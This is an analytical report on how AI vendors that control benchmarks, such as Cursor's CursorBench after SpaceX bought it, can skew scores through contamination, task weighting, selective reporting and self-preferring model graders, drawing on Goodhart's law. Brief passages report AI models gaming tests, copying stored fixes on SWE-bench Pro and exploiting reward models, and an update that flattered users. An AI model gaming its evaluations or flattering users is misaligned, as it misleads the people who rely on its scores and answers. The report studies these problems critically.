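Sonnet 5 at its High setting is the best comparison for Composer because it scored less than a point higher on version 3.2. Between versions 3.2 and 4.0, Sonnet lost 26.1 points and Composer lost 28.4. All 26 entries that appear on both leaderboards fell by at least 21 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol at its Medium setting fell slightly further than Composer. Version 4.0 added long jobs, such as investigating a problem or supervising other running programs, which were harder for all the models. Composer's drop is therefore very weak evidence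 of whether Cursor had tuned it to the earlier tasks.

The earlier, smaller drop is more suspicious. Between 3.1 and 3.2, Composer lost 7.1 points, more than any of the other 15 entries on both leaderboards. The median loss among the others was 2.4 points, and the largest was 5.9, for GPT-5.5 at its Extra High setting. We would expect this pattern if Cursor had fitted Composer to the older tasks, but also if Composer was weak at following instructions and using advanced tools, which were the new kinds of problem in 3.2. Separate scores for the old and new tasks would help distinguish these explanations, but the leaderboard gives only one score per entry.

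Composer also lost its price advantage, in results that Cursor published while still selling the model. On version 3.2, no cheaper entry scored higher than Composer, but on 4.0 eleven did. One of them, Claude Haiku 5.5 at its High setting, scored 42.3% at $0.32 a task, while Composer scored 27.7% at $0.68.

### Cursor's own code gets into the training data

The March 2026 technical report described CursorBench as "completely avoiding train-set contamination" because its tasks came from real sessions instead of public code. Jain wrote only that taking tasks from internal code and other controlled sources reduces the risk.

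In July 2026 Cursor released Grok 4.5, which it had trained jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its codebase. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, though Cursor did not know exactly how large. Cursor left the benchmark out of its launch chart, promised to exclude the snapshot from future training and said it was working on a larger update to the test. But it included Grok 4.5 on the CursorBench 3.2 leaderboard, with an asterisk and an explanation. The model's best entry scored 66.7%, tying for sixth place with Opus 5 at the High setting.

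Outsiders can't easily contaminate tasks drawn from a company's own code. Google may accidentally collect public bug fixes from the web, but it won't find Cursor's internal code there. But Cursor has that code on its own machines, close to where it trains its models. During Composer 2's training, it regularly measured how well the model could predict the internal codebase, which is a legitimate check as long as the model never learns from the same text. Grok 4.5 also learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data about how people work with code and AI agents, and CursorBench tasks begin as sessions of this kind. To protect the test, Cursor has to filter its own material out of the training data every time it trains a model.

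If Cursor's code accidentally leaks into training at Cursor, only the models that Cursor helped to train benefit, so they may move up the ranking. When the answers to public tasks leak, they can reach every developer's models, as they did with SWE-bench Verified, and competing scores may rise together.

How much Grok 4.5 gained depends partly on the date of the snapshot. If Cursor took it after an engineer had completed a task, it may contain the accepted solution. From an older snapshot, the model would still have learned the names of files and functions and the habits of the people who wrote them, which helps when the whole request is 390 characters long. Cursor could estimate the effect by comparing Grok's results on tasks from before and after the snapshot, but its notes on the incident don't include this comparison.

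Cursor deserves credit for disclosing the mistake, since outsiders had no access to the private tasks and training data needed to find it. For the same reason, buyers have to rely on Cursor to notice and report the next one.

### SpaceX buys Cursor

On 14 August 2026, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX, which it had been working with since April, had acquired it. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) put the price at $60 billion. Cursor already had its own models to promote, but it had also presented itself as a place to use other companies' models. After the acquisition, CursorBench belonged to a company that competes directly with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

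A week after the purchase, Musk announced on X that Grok 4.6 had taken first place on CursorBench. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026), the post he shared gave Grok 70.8% on version 3.2, Fable 5 70.5% and Opus 5 70.0%. The article advised caution about benchmark results that vendors promote, and Cursor itself has warned that gaps this small may mean nothing. Costs differed much more, at $2.81 a task for Grok and $17.32 for Fable 5.

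Grok 4.6 lost its lead in the next version, 4.0, where it scored 41.4% and came 39th, 5.2 points behind Opus 5. Its score fell by 29.4 points, the largest drop among the 26 entries on both leaderboards, and its cost per task more than doubled to $6.10. One possible reason is that Grok 4.6 was better at the shorter jobs in version 3.2 than at long ones. Luck probably played a part too, because a model that comes first by 0.3 points has often scored higher than it would on a repeat run. Contamination is a less likely explanation if Cursor kept its promise to remove the snapshot, though outsiders can't confirm that it did.

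The version 4.0 results are the best evidence against simple rigging. Cursor published them in early November, nearly three months after the sale. Anthropic had the top five entries, led by Opus 5.5 with 57.8%. The best Grok entry, the newer Grok 4.7, came twentieth with 46.3%. SpaceX could have told Cursor to keep version 3.2 if it had wanted Grok at the top of the leaderboard.

Cursor then made a smaller revision, version 4.1, which changed the instruction-following problems and gave the models more time. Google's Gemini 4 Neon led with 65.4%, and the best Grok entry came 22nd with 48.6%. Six of the eight Grok entries that appear on both 4.0 and 4.1 improved, compared with six of the 29 entries from other developers. On average, the Grok entries gained 1.3 points and the others lost 1.5.

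The extra time may explain this. At its Extra High setting, Grok 4.7 took 110 steps per task on version 4.1, up from 88, and used 29% more tokens, which suggests that the old limit had been cutting it short. Opus 5.5 at its highest setting took fewer steps than before. A longer limit may well be fairer to customers, who can often wait. Still, the owner of a test makes many reasonable choices like this one, and each can raise or lower its own product's score by a point or two without anyone falsifying a result. Here the shift was too small to change Grok's standing much.

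The owner has more freedom in its advertising. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* announces the 48.6% and repeats it in a table with one row and no rivals. A separate comparison uses version 4.0 and includes GPT-5.6 Sol, which Grok beats, and Fable 5.1, which beats Grok by 5.5 points. It leaves out Opus 5.5, which beats Grok by 11.5 points. The full leaderboard is public, so Cursor is not hiding the result, but a customer who reads only the product page will get a more flattering impression of Grok.

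Rivals can also affect the ranking by refusing to take part. In August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company decided this because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. The Next Web reported that OpenAI also withheld its forthcoming Astra model. This is probably why the newest OpenAI model on versions 4.0 and 4.1 is GPT-5.6, whose best entry came 35th on both. The leaderboard doesn't include OpenAI's newest models, so a reader who doesn't know about the dispute could easily conclude that OpenAI had fallen far behind.

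At the end of November SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, noted that it keeps the agent harness that made Cursor popular. It also still offers models from Anthropic and Google, and AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that OpenAI's existing models remain available for now, because the November cut-off was extended with no new date. But the tool is now named after one of the models it offers, and many developers had picked Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about whose model they used, as Ehsan (2026) observed in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*.

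## Why does optimising for a score distort quality, and what does control of the score add?

When Cursor revised its test, Composer 2.5's score changed although the model did not. A company can also raise its score without improving its product, or even while making it worse, by concentrating on what earns marks. Economists and computer scientists have studied this second problem for decades, and it arises even on tests that no vendor controls. Vendor control of the test adds to the problem, as simple arithmetic can show.

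### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In the 1970s central banks tried to restrain inflation by setting targets for the growth of the money supply, which had until then moved fairly predictably with the rest of the economy. The pattern soon broke down. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In a later account, reproduced in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart says he meant the line as a joke, but one based on something he had observed. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 could have disturbed many economic relationships, but the ones that policymakers had chosen as targets broke down the most.

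The popular version of the law is more sweeping: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern formulation to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. Goodhart described only a tendency, which fits benchmarks better because a score can lose much of its value as a measure and still separate a good product from a very poor one.

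Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion in the same decade. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his warning that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of Campbell's examples was a Soviet nail factory, which made the largest nails if planners judged its output by weight and the smallest if they judged it by number.

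Campbell's law covers damage to the score and damage to the product, and either can occur without the other. Contamination makes a score less reliable, but customers may get much the same product as before. If engineers neglect whatever the test leaves out, customers get a worse product, even though the score may accurately measure what the test covers.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms behind these laws, and the mechanisms often occur together. In each, someone cares about a goal but has to choose by a metric. With AI products, that person may be an engineer choosing between versions of a model or a buyer choosing between vendors.

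Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the score. Suppose Larch, the imaginary seller of a coding assistant, tests 20 versions and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner is probably both good and lucky. If quality and luck are independent and both follow a bell curve, the expected share of a version's lead over the average that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If quality has a standard deviation of 3 points and luck has a standard deviation of 2, that share is 9/13. The expected quality of a version that scores 10 points above the average is then about 7 points above the average.

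This mechanism can't be avoided as long as the metric is inexact, but it does limited harm. Gao and colleagues point out that if noise of this kind were the only problem, a higher score would always mean higher expected quality, though less than the score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on AI systems that reason about a world they are part of, considers this the easiest form to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy the metric is can discount the result. In its example, a basketball coach who picks players by height alone gets better players than by picking at random, but the tallest candidates are rarely the best.

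Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a product outside the range in which the metric was a good guide. Among ordinary chatbot answers, longer ones may usually be more helpful, so a grader trained on them learns to reward length. A chatbot optimised against that grader will write answers far longer than any the grader learned from, and the extra length may be padding. Gao and colleagues saw this in other experiments at OpenAI, where optimised models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

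Sometimes the metric was always a rough approximation, like a straight line fitted to a gentle curve. In other cases, the relationship between the metric and what it measures changes beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Something similar happened with SWE-bench Verified once models had solved nearly all its fair tasks.

In causal Goodhart, the metric and the goal are correlated for a reason that the company's change doesn't affect. Programmers who understand a fault can usually explain it, so correct repairs may tend to have clear comments. If Larch trains its assistant to comment on everything, a grader that rewards comments will give higher marks to repairs that are no better. Even one added comment can have this effect, so the metric need not be pushed to an extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher whose pupils take two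 tests with correlated scores. If the teacher trains them in general test-taking skills, they may do better on both, but their result on one test is then a weaker predictor of their result on the other.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it the closest of the four variants to Campbell's law. They illustrate it with a story, possibly a legend, in which the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Similarly, an AI vendor that knows buyers choose by score can train its model on tasks that closely resemble the test.

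The AI model itself can also manipulate the score. Gao and colleagues thought the models they studied in 2022 were too weak to manipulate the grader, but warned that later ones might. By 2026, some models were copying stored fixes on SWE-bench Pro.

In all four mechanisms, whoever picks the metric is assumed to want the goal it stands for. The authorities in the cobra story, for example, wanted fewer snakes. A vendor that writes a test for its customers may want a better product, but it also wants a higher score than its rivals, and it can get one by changing the metric.

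### Effort moves to what the test rewards

Many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure output and pay for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, attribute this to most jobs having several parts. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' scores on basic skills tests, the teachers may spend less time encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. If a factory pays by the piece, workers may produce more pieces of lower quality, or wear out the machines.

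In the model, an employee divides a limited amount of attention between tasks, and how burdensome they find the work depends only on the total attention they give. The employer sees a noisy measure of performance on some or all of the tasks and can offer a bonus for each. A bonus for one task draws effort away from the rest, so the right size of the bonus depends on how well the employer can measure the *other* tasks. If the employer can't measure a very important task, the best bonus for the measured task may be zero, as long as people will do a reasonable amount of work without it. The employer can also split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to somebody else.

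An AI company can follow this advice internally. It can refuse to tie engineers' pay to benchmark scores, or assign a separate team to improve qualities that are hard to measure. But it can't stop buyers from rewarding the score. It also knows much better how to improve the measured qualities than the unmeasured ones. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that developers have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores, though doing so is expensive, than of how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

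A small example shows how much quality can be lost. Suppose a coding assistant has two qualities: *x*, how often its repairs work, and *y*, how easy its code is to maintain. Each equals 10 times the square root of the effort spent on it, so four times the effort gives only twice the quality. The vendor has 100 units of effort to spend. Users care equally about both qualities, so the product's value to them is 0.5*x* + 0.5*y*. The benchmark mostly tests whether repairs work, so its score is 0.9*x* + 0.1*y*.

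If the vendor splits its effort evenly, both qualities are 70.7, and so are the score and the user value. No other split is better for users. The vendor maximises the score by moving effort from *y* to *x* until another unit of effort would raise the score equally in either place. At that point, *x* gets 81 times as much effort as *y*, because the score gives *x* 9 times the weight of *y* and the square root turns this ratio into 9².

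| Effort on *x* | Effort on *y* | Score | User value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| 60 | 40 | 76.0 | 70.4 |
| 80 | 20 | 85.0 | 67.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 88.5 | 63.2 |
| 98.8 | 1.2 | 90.6 | 55.2 |

The first step, moving ten units of effort, adds more than 5 points to the score, while users lose less than half a point. The last step adds 2 points to the score, and users lose 8. A vendor with a comfortable lead has little reason to take that last step, but one a single point behind may well take it.

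Chasing the score doesn't always hurt users. If a vendor had neglected *x*, putting 20 units of effort into it and 80 into *y*, user value would start at 67.1. It would rise as the vendor moved effort towards *x*, reach 70.7 at the even split, and fall only after that. Competition over scores may also lead vendors to put in more effort overall. A vendor that spent 164 units in the most lopsided way in the table would give users the same 70.7 as one that split 100 units evenly. A benchmark can therefore distort every product in a market and still leave users better off, if competition over it increases vendors' total effort enough.

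### Quality can rise before it falls

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this kind of rise and fall in 2022. They studied reward models, which are proxies for human judgement, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Companies use them to train chatbots because they are cheaper than asking people about every answer.

Collecting enough human judgements to measure the effect would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers, then optimised a chatbot against one of the smaller models. They tested both best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one the smaller model scores highest, and reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself. With both methods, the gold model's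 score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

For best-of-*n* sampling, a simple formula fitted the results:

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the chatbot's behaviour has moved from its starting point, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β measures how quickly the proxy begins to mislead. The formula implies that quality peaks when *d* reaches α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at α/β. The researchers chose the formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, with the logarithm of *d* in place of the second *d*.

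Training against a reward model distorted the chatbot's behaviour less when the reward model was larger or had more training data. Penalising the chatbot for moving too far from its starting point, a common safeguard, worked no better than stopping early. The researchers calculated that periodically collecting fresh judgements and retraining the reward model should reduce the extremal part of the problem but not the regressional part. By the same logic, a vendor that renews its test tasks can keep the test closer to what its products now do, but the top score will still contain some luck.

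These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, which are far weaker than today's, and a model of the same type as the proxy stood in for the humans. Real people also misjudge answers, which adds another gap between the score and what they want. The exact curves may not apply to current products, but later theoretical work supports the finding that optimising for a proxy can improve quality up to a point and then reduce it.

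*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that whether too much optimisation is merely useless or harmful depends on how often the metric makes very large errors. If a grader is usually off by a point or two, the highest-scoring answers are good answers that also had some luck. If a grader is normally accurate but gives full marks to any answer containing a certain confident phrase, a modest search will mostly find good answers, while an exhaustive one will find answers with the phrase. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this line of work to cases where the error is not independent of the goal. OpenAI had a related problem in a live product in 2025 and withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users.

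### What control adds

A vendor that controls a test can raise its product's score without changing the product, whereas it would have to change the product to score better on a university's test. For example, suppose a vendor's finished coding assistant has *x* = 85 and *y* = 60, while its rival's has *x* = 60 and *y* = 85. With equal weights, both score 72.5, which is also what each is worth to users. If the vendor sets the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, its assistant scores 82.5 and the rival's scores 62.5. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 still give the vendor a lead of 75 to 70.

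These weights need not be stated as numbers. If nine out of ten tasks check whether a repair works and one checks whether the code is easy to maintain, a plain average gives working repairs a weight of 0.9 and maintainability a weight of 0.1. Larch's choice of programming languages would give it a similar advantage without any discussion of weights.

If buyers take the score seriously, the rival has to respond, and the vendor's control of the score then distorts effort further. Under the square-root rule, each of these two products took about 108 units of effort. If both companies spent those units purely to raise the score, they would tie again at 94.2 and the vendor would lose its lead, but each product would be worth only 57.4 to users instead of 72.5.

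A vendor that controls reporting can gain a lead even if the weights are fair. Suppose Larch tests ten equally good variants of its assistant once each and publishes the best result. If luck follows a bell curve and the ten results are independent, the best will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the variants' true level. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that is a gain of about 3 points, so a rival that tests one variant and publishes the result would need a product about 3 points better to look equal. The best of two variants gains only about 0.6 standard deviations and the best of a hundred about 2.5, so the first few extra attempts add the most. The gain shrinks if the variants are so alike that they all succeed and fail on the same tasks.

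Most of these distortions can arise without bad faith. Engineers who want a better product will drift towards *x* if the score is the feedback they see every day. A company whose customers mainly ask for repairs that work may honestly believe that weights of 0.9 and 0.1 are right. Releasing the best-scoring of ten variants is sensible, but the published score will be inflated even if nobody on the team has thought about luck. A company acts in bad faith when it picks the weights because of who will win, or hides the other nine results because they would make buyers trust the published score less. The score is equally wrong whether the company acted honestly or not, and a buyer who sees only the score can't tell which happened.

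### A simulated market

The examples so far involve one or two companies and a single test. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a whole market in which many parties react to benchmark scores and to each other. The simulation has six AI developers, a test-maker, a media outlet, a regulator, four types of investor and 51 groups of customers. Each product has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and working as an agent. Each benchmark weights these abilities differently, and the developers can't see the weights but gradually learn to guess them from their scores.

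Each run of the simulated market lasts 40 rounds. In each round, the developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, the test-maker publishes scores, and the customers, investors and regulator respond. Language models make the decisions for developers, investors and the regulator in some runs, and fixed rules make them in others. A developer's published score on each benchmark is its best so far, so it can never fall, which builds a form of selective reporting into the simulation.

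The researchers compared each published score with customer satisfaction, which they calculated from the product's true abilities and customers' needs. For each benchmark, they gave most weight to the customers whose needs match what it tests. A positive gap between score and satisfaction means the score overstates how well the product satisfies customers.

In the runs where language models made the decisions, making all 13 benchmarks private narrowed the gap on ten and widened it on three. Those three were Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning, and the gap on them widened in all ten matched runs. In the runs with fixed rules, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks and widened on four.

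A private benchmark can inflate scores, as happened with Clinical Reasoning. The benchmark mostly rewards knowledge, but the developers had invested more in reasoning because the 13 benchmarks together give it more weight. The private version shifted a little weight from knowledge to reasoning, so scores rose even though the products were no better at what these customers needed. When the researchers kept the weights the same and made only the reporting private, this pattern was no longer consistent.

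In this simulation, making a test private means giving it somewhat different weights. This one difference represents contamination, training on similar tasks and deliberately hard private questions, so the results can't show which of these matters most. The researchers also chose the benchmarks' weights and the customers' needs. When they changed the starting set of benchmarks, the gap on Clinical and Legal Reasoning no longer widened in the rule-based runs. Private tests did little to improve the simulated products. In the rule-based runs, 93–96% of the change in the gap came from grading the same abilities differently.

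Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards. Their main experiment also leaves out two things that matter for vendor-controlled tests: a test-maker with a product to sell, and buyers who run their own trials, as large companies often do. The simulation gives a reason to check what a private test rewards before trusting it, but we can't infer from the counts of ten and three how many real tests would improve.

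### Is control of a test a form of market power?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model a company that can spend money on improving its product, tuning the product to a benchmark or influencing the benchmark itself. Influence raises the weight of tasks on which the company does well, and includes choosing which abilities to test and when to retire tasks that have become unfavourable. The company gains more from influence when more money or reputation depends on the score, and when the people who design the test are easier to sway. A vendor that writes its own test has no outside designer to persuade, so it needs to spend very little on this kind of influence.

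Esposito and Zhang see a second market failure. Everybody can use a good public benchmark, but whoever pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit, so companies spend less on valid tests than would be best for society. They have more reason to pay for tests that make their products look good, because they keep more of the benefit. A market could therefore have many benchmarks but very few trustworthy ones.

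The paper's own data support only part of this argument. They show that experts earn more for harder tasks, which supports the claim that good test questions are expensive, but they don't measure how often vendors slant their tests or how much business vendors gain by doing so. The data also come from micro1, a platform that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation and has a commercial interest in the view that such experts are scarce.

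The model also assumes that buyers keep rewarding the score. If they know that a vendor wrote a test, they can discount its results, and a vendor caught misleading them may lose their trust in everything else it publishes. Influence over a test should therefore be worth most when the test looks independent. Concern for its reputation may be one reason Cursor, under SpaceX's ownership, published a ranking with Anthropic's models in the top five places. In one run of Dave and colleagues' simulation, the leading developer lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single round after a serious incident. But customers in the simulation learn about incidents from the news, whereas a biased choice of private tasks may never be discovered and so may never damage the vendor's reputation.

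Rival tests are another defence. Suppose the rival from the earlier example publishes its own benchmark, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9. On that benchmark, it wins by 82.5 to 62.5, and a buyer who averages the two benchmarks gets the correct score of 72.5 for both products. Rivals also have the motive and the skill to find faults in each other's tests, as Datacurve did with SWE-bench Pro. But biases cancel out only if they point in different directions. If every vendor finds it easier to grade whether code works than whether people can maintain it, all their tests may favour *x*, and averaging them won't remove the bias.

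The computer scientist Moritz Hardt offers a more general defence of benchmarks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) accepts the usual criticisms, including that competition encourages gaming. But Hardt's essay of the same title argues that benchmarks have driven progress anyway, because rankings are more robust than the scores behind them. The main evidence comes from ImageNet, an image recognition test over which companies competed fiercely in the 2010s. Models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other image collections too, although their exact scores changed. Researchers also built ImageNot, a collection that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different from it as they could make it. When they retrained the important models of the period on ImageNot from scratch, the ranking was the same.

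In the example with *x* and *y*, suppose one company has 100 units of effort and another has 120, and both do whatever gives the highest score. They score 90.6 and 99.2, and their products are worth 55.2 and 60.5 to users. Both scores greatly overstate the products' value, but the better product still ranks first. The ranking fails when companies don't put the same priority on the score. A company that splits 110 units evenly scores only 74.2 and ranks below the company that used its 100 units to maximise its score, although its product is worth 19 points more to users.

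Hardt considers this a serious problem for language models. Image models in the ImageNet period learned from the same training data, but today's developers choose their own, so a worse model may score higher because it was better prepared for the test. Hardt suggests giving every model the same training on the task before testing it. Rankings that combine many tasks can also be unstable, because adding a weak model can change the order of the strongest ones. Language models used as graders tend to favour their own answers, so a vendor that uses its own model as grader may bias the result without meaning to. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt believes that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

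Hardt's evidence is a stronger reply to Goodhart than to Esposito and Zhang. It shows that a ranking can survive years of intense competition over a test, but that test was ImageNet, which university researchers built, and the competing companies did not choose its images. In the example of the two finished products, one company's choice of weights turned a tie into a 20-point lead. Repeating that test would give the same winner every time, because the bias is in the choice of tasks. A buyer would have to compare it with someone else's test to find out that the products were equally good.

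## Do vendors' published results favour their own products?

When outsiders test the same version of a product in the same way, they usually get a score close to the vendor's. Larger gaps appear when the vendor tested a different version, used more generous settings or published only some of its results, and in these ways a vendor can mislead buyers even if every number it publishes is accurate.

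### Do the scores hold up when someone else runs the test?

Epoch AI compared reported scores on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond with its own results for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% |
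| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company endorsed. Six of the other seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch measured, but the seven reported scores averaged only 1.1 points above Epoch's. No single gap was statistically significant. The lowest p-value was 0.32, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

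Epoch's standard errors ran from 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer would have had to overstate its score by roughly 4 to 6 points before this test flagged it. The comparison is good evidence against large exaggeration, but it can't rule out an overstatement of a point or two. Epoch also considered whether developers had asked the model each question many times and submitted the most common answer, and found no sign of it. However, GPQA Diamond is an easy benchmark to reproduce because its questions are multiple choice, which leaves the tester no code to run and very little grading to dispute.

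A wider comparison found a larger gap. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), Sam Donahue's project at the research fellowship programme SPAR, compared 194 pairs of scores, each pair from a developer and an independent tester running the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

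SPAR's *How We Built This*, which describes the project's methods, gives an example in which the two scores differ by only 0.2 points, and calls this typical of the average. That must be a mistake, since 0.2 lies far outside the interval and *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) again gives the average as 5.0. The example, which concerns the Chinese model MiMo-V2-Flash on GPQA Diamond, fits Epoch's finding that scores on that benchmark hold up well. It also suggests that much of the average excess comes from other tests.

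A buyer would find a gap of roughly five points between two published scores, and exaggeration may not explain all of it. Donahue used language models to match product names across three databases and, where records were incomplete, to judge whether two testers had used the same settings. Some pairs may therefore compare a product at its highest effort setting with the same product at a lower one. Donahue's own audit lists 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards the reasoning versions of models.

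Organisations that test the same model often report different scores. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 public results and found 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same measure. In 94 of these, the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences are due to sampling noise, which the 5% threshold does not account for. But noise should lower developers' scores as often as it raises them, and in Donahue's data developers' scores were higher on average. If developers tend to test their products under better conditions than outsiders do, this pattern would appear even when every score is accurate.

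### The same benchmark under different conditions

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had commissioned from mathematicians. Earlier models had solved about 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and when Epoch tested the released model, it solved about 10%.

Epoch offered several explanations. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or let the model compute for longer on each problem. The two companies also used different sets of problems, 180 for OpenAI and 290 for Epoch, and OpenAI had changed the model before release, tuning it for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower result, from a less intensive run, that was close to what Epoch later measured. Both headline figures could therefore be accurate, but a customer who expected the product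 to solve a quarter of the problems got one that solved a tenth.

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Epoch kept this secret until the o3 announcement, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Branford and Kraft argue that such a deal undermines the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking.

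Critics are right that outsiders could not check OpenAI's promise. But there is no public evidence that OpenAI broke it, and a model that had memorised the solutions would probably have scored well above 10%, unless later tuning had erased them. Epoch also published a result that embarrassed OpenAI, which had funded the benchmark. Keeping the funding secret did more damage than the funding itself, because for weeks readers thought no AI vendor had a stake in FrontierMath.

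With o3, the model, the harness and the problems may all have differed between the two tests. Grok 4.5's scores on the coding benchmark DeepSWE are hard to compare for a similar reason. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter article about the launch, reports that Grok 4.5 scored 62.0% on version 1.0, in a test run by the model's maker, and 53% on version 1.1 in a neutral harness. Claude Fable 5 scored 70% on version 1.1. Both the benchmark and the harness had changed, so the nine-point drop is not enough reason to distrust all the company's charts, as the newsletter does. If the same testers had run another model on both versions, its scores would help show how much of the drop came from harder tasks.

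A single test setting can also skew a comparison in the vendor's favour. Chan describes in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* how OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024 with a score of 88.7% on MMLU, an exam benchmark. GPT-4o had reasoned step by step before answering, but the rivals in the same chart had not. Under the rivals' conditions it scored 87.2%, which cut its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI disclosed in the caption how it had tested GPT-4o but did not make clear that the other models had answered without step-by-step reasoning.

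Chan, an AI safety researcher, found that specific claims about scores in launch announcements are "almost always correct" and that the problem is what companies compare. This agrees with Epoch's later results on GPQA Diamond.

### Models that grade their own work

The choice of grader is another test condition, and it matters most when there is no answer key. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how much a language model favours its own work. They work at K-Dense, which sells an AI agent for scientists, but they did not include that agent in the test. They took the opening requests from 178 customer sessions, with any attached files, and ran each one with nine models in a standard harness.

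Three language models then graded all 1,602 results out of 10, without being told which model had produced each one. A score of 8 meant that a scientist would accept the work with minor edits. Two of the graders, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also among the models being graded. The average scores for the two leading models depended heavily on the grader.

| Grader | Score for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score for Claude Opus 5 |
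|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 6.40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 8.20 | 8.29 |

GPT-5.6 Sol came first in the combined ranking, by 0.42 points. Both of the other graders put Claude Opus 5 first.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of the three graders, but it was less strict with its own work. It scored the other eight models about one point lower than the other two graders did, and itself only about 0.2 points lower, a difference of 0.83 points in its own favour. Brueckner and colleagues call this difference self-preference. Comparing against the other graders' scores removes the effects of overall strictness and of the quality of the model's work. For Grok 4.5, the same calculation gave only 0.11 points.

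GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, second out of nine, while the other graders ranked it fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol may have given higher marks for a familiar style, or for things that OpenAI's models do well. Brueckner and colleagues can't separate these explanations. No human scientist graded the work, so nobody knows whether GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong about Claude.

A company that grades with its own model may get a ranking that other graders would reverse, even if it hides every product's name. Grok's result shows that the size of this effect varies between models, so a tester has to measure it. A model from a company with no product in the comparison is usually a safer grader.

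### Publishing the best of many

The best-known dispute about selective publication concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers had tested several private versions of a model there and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

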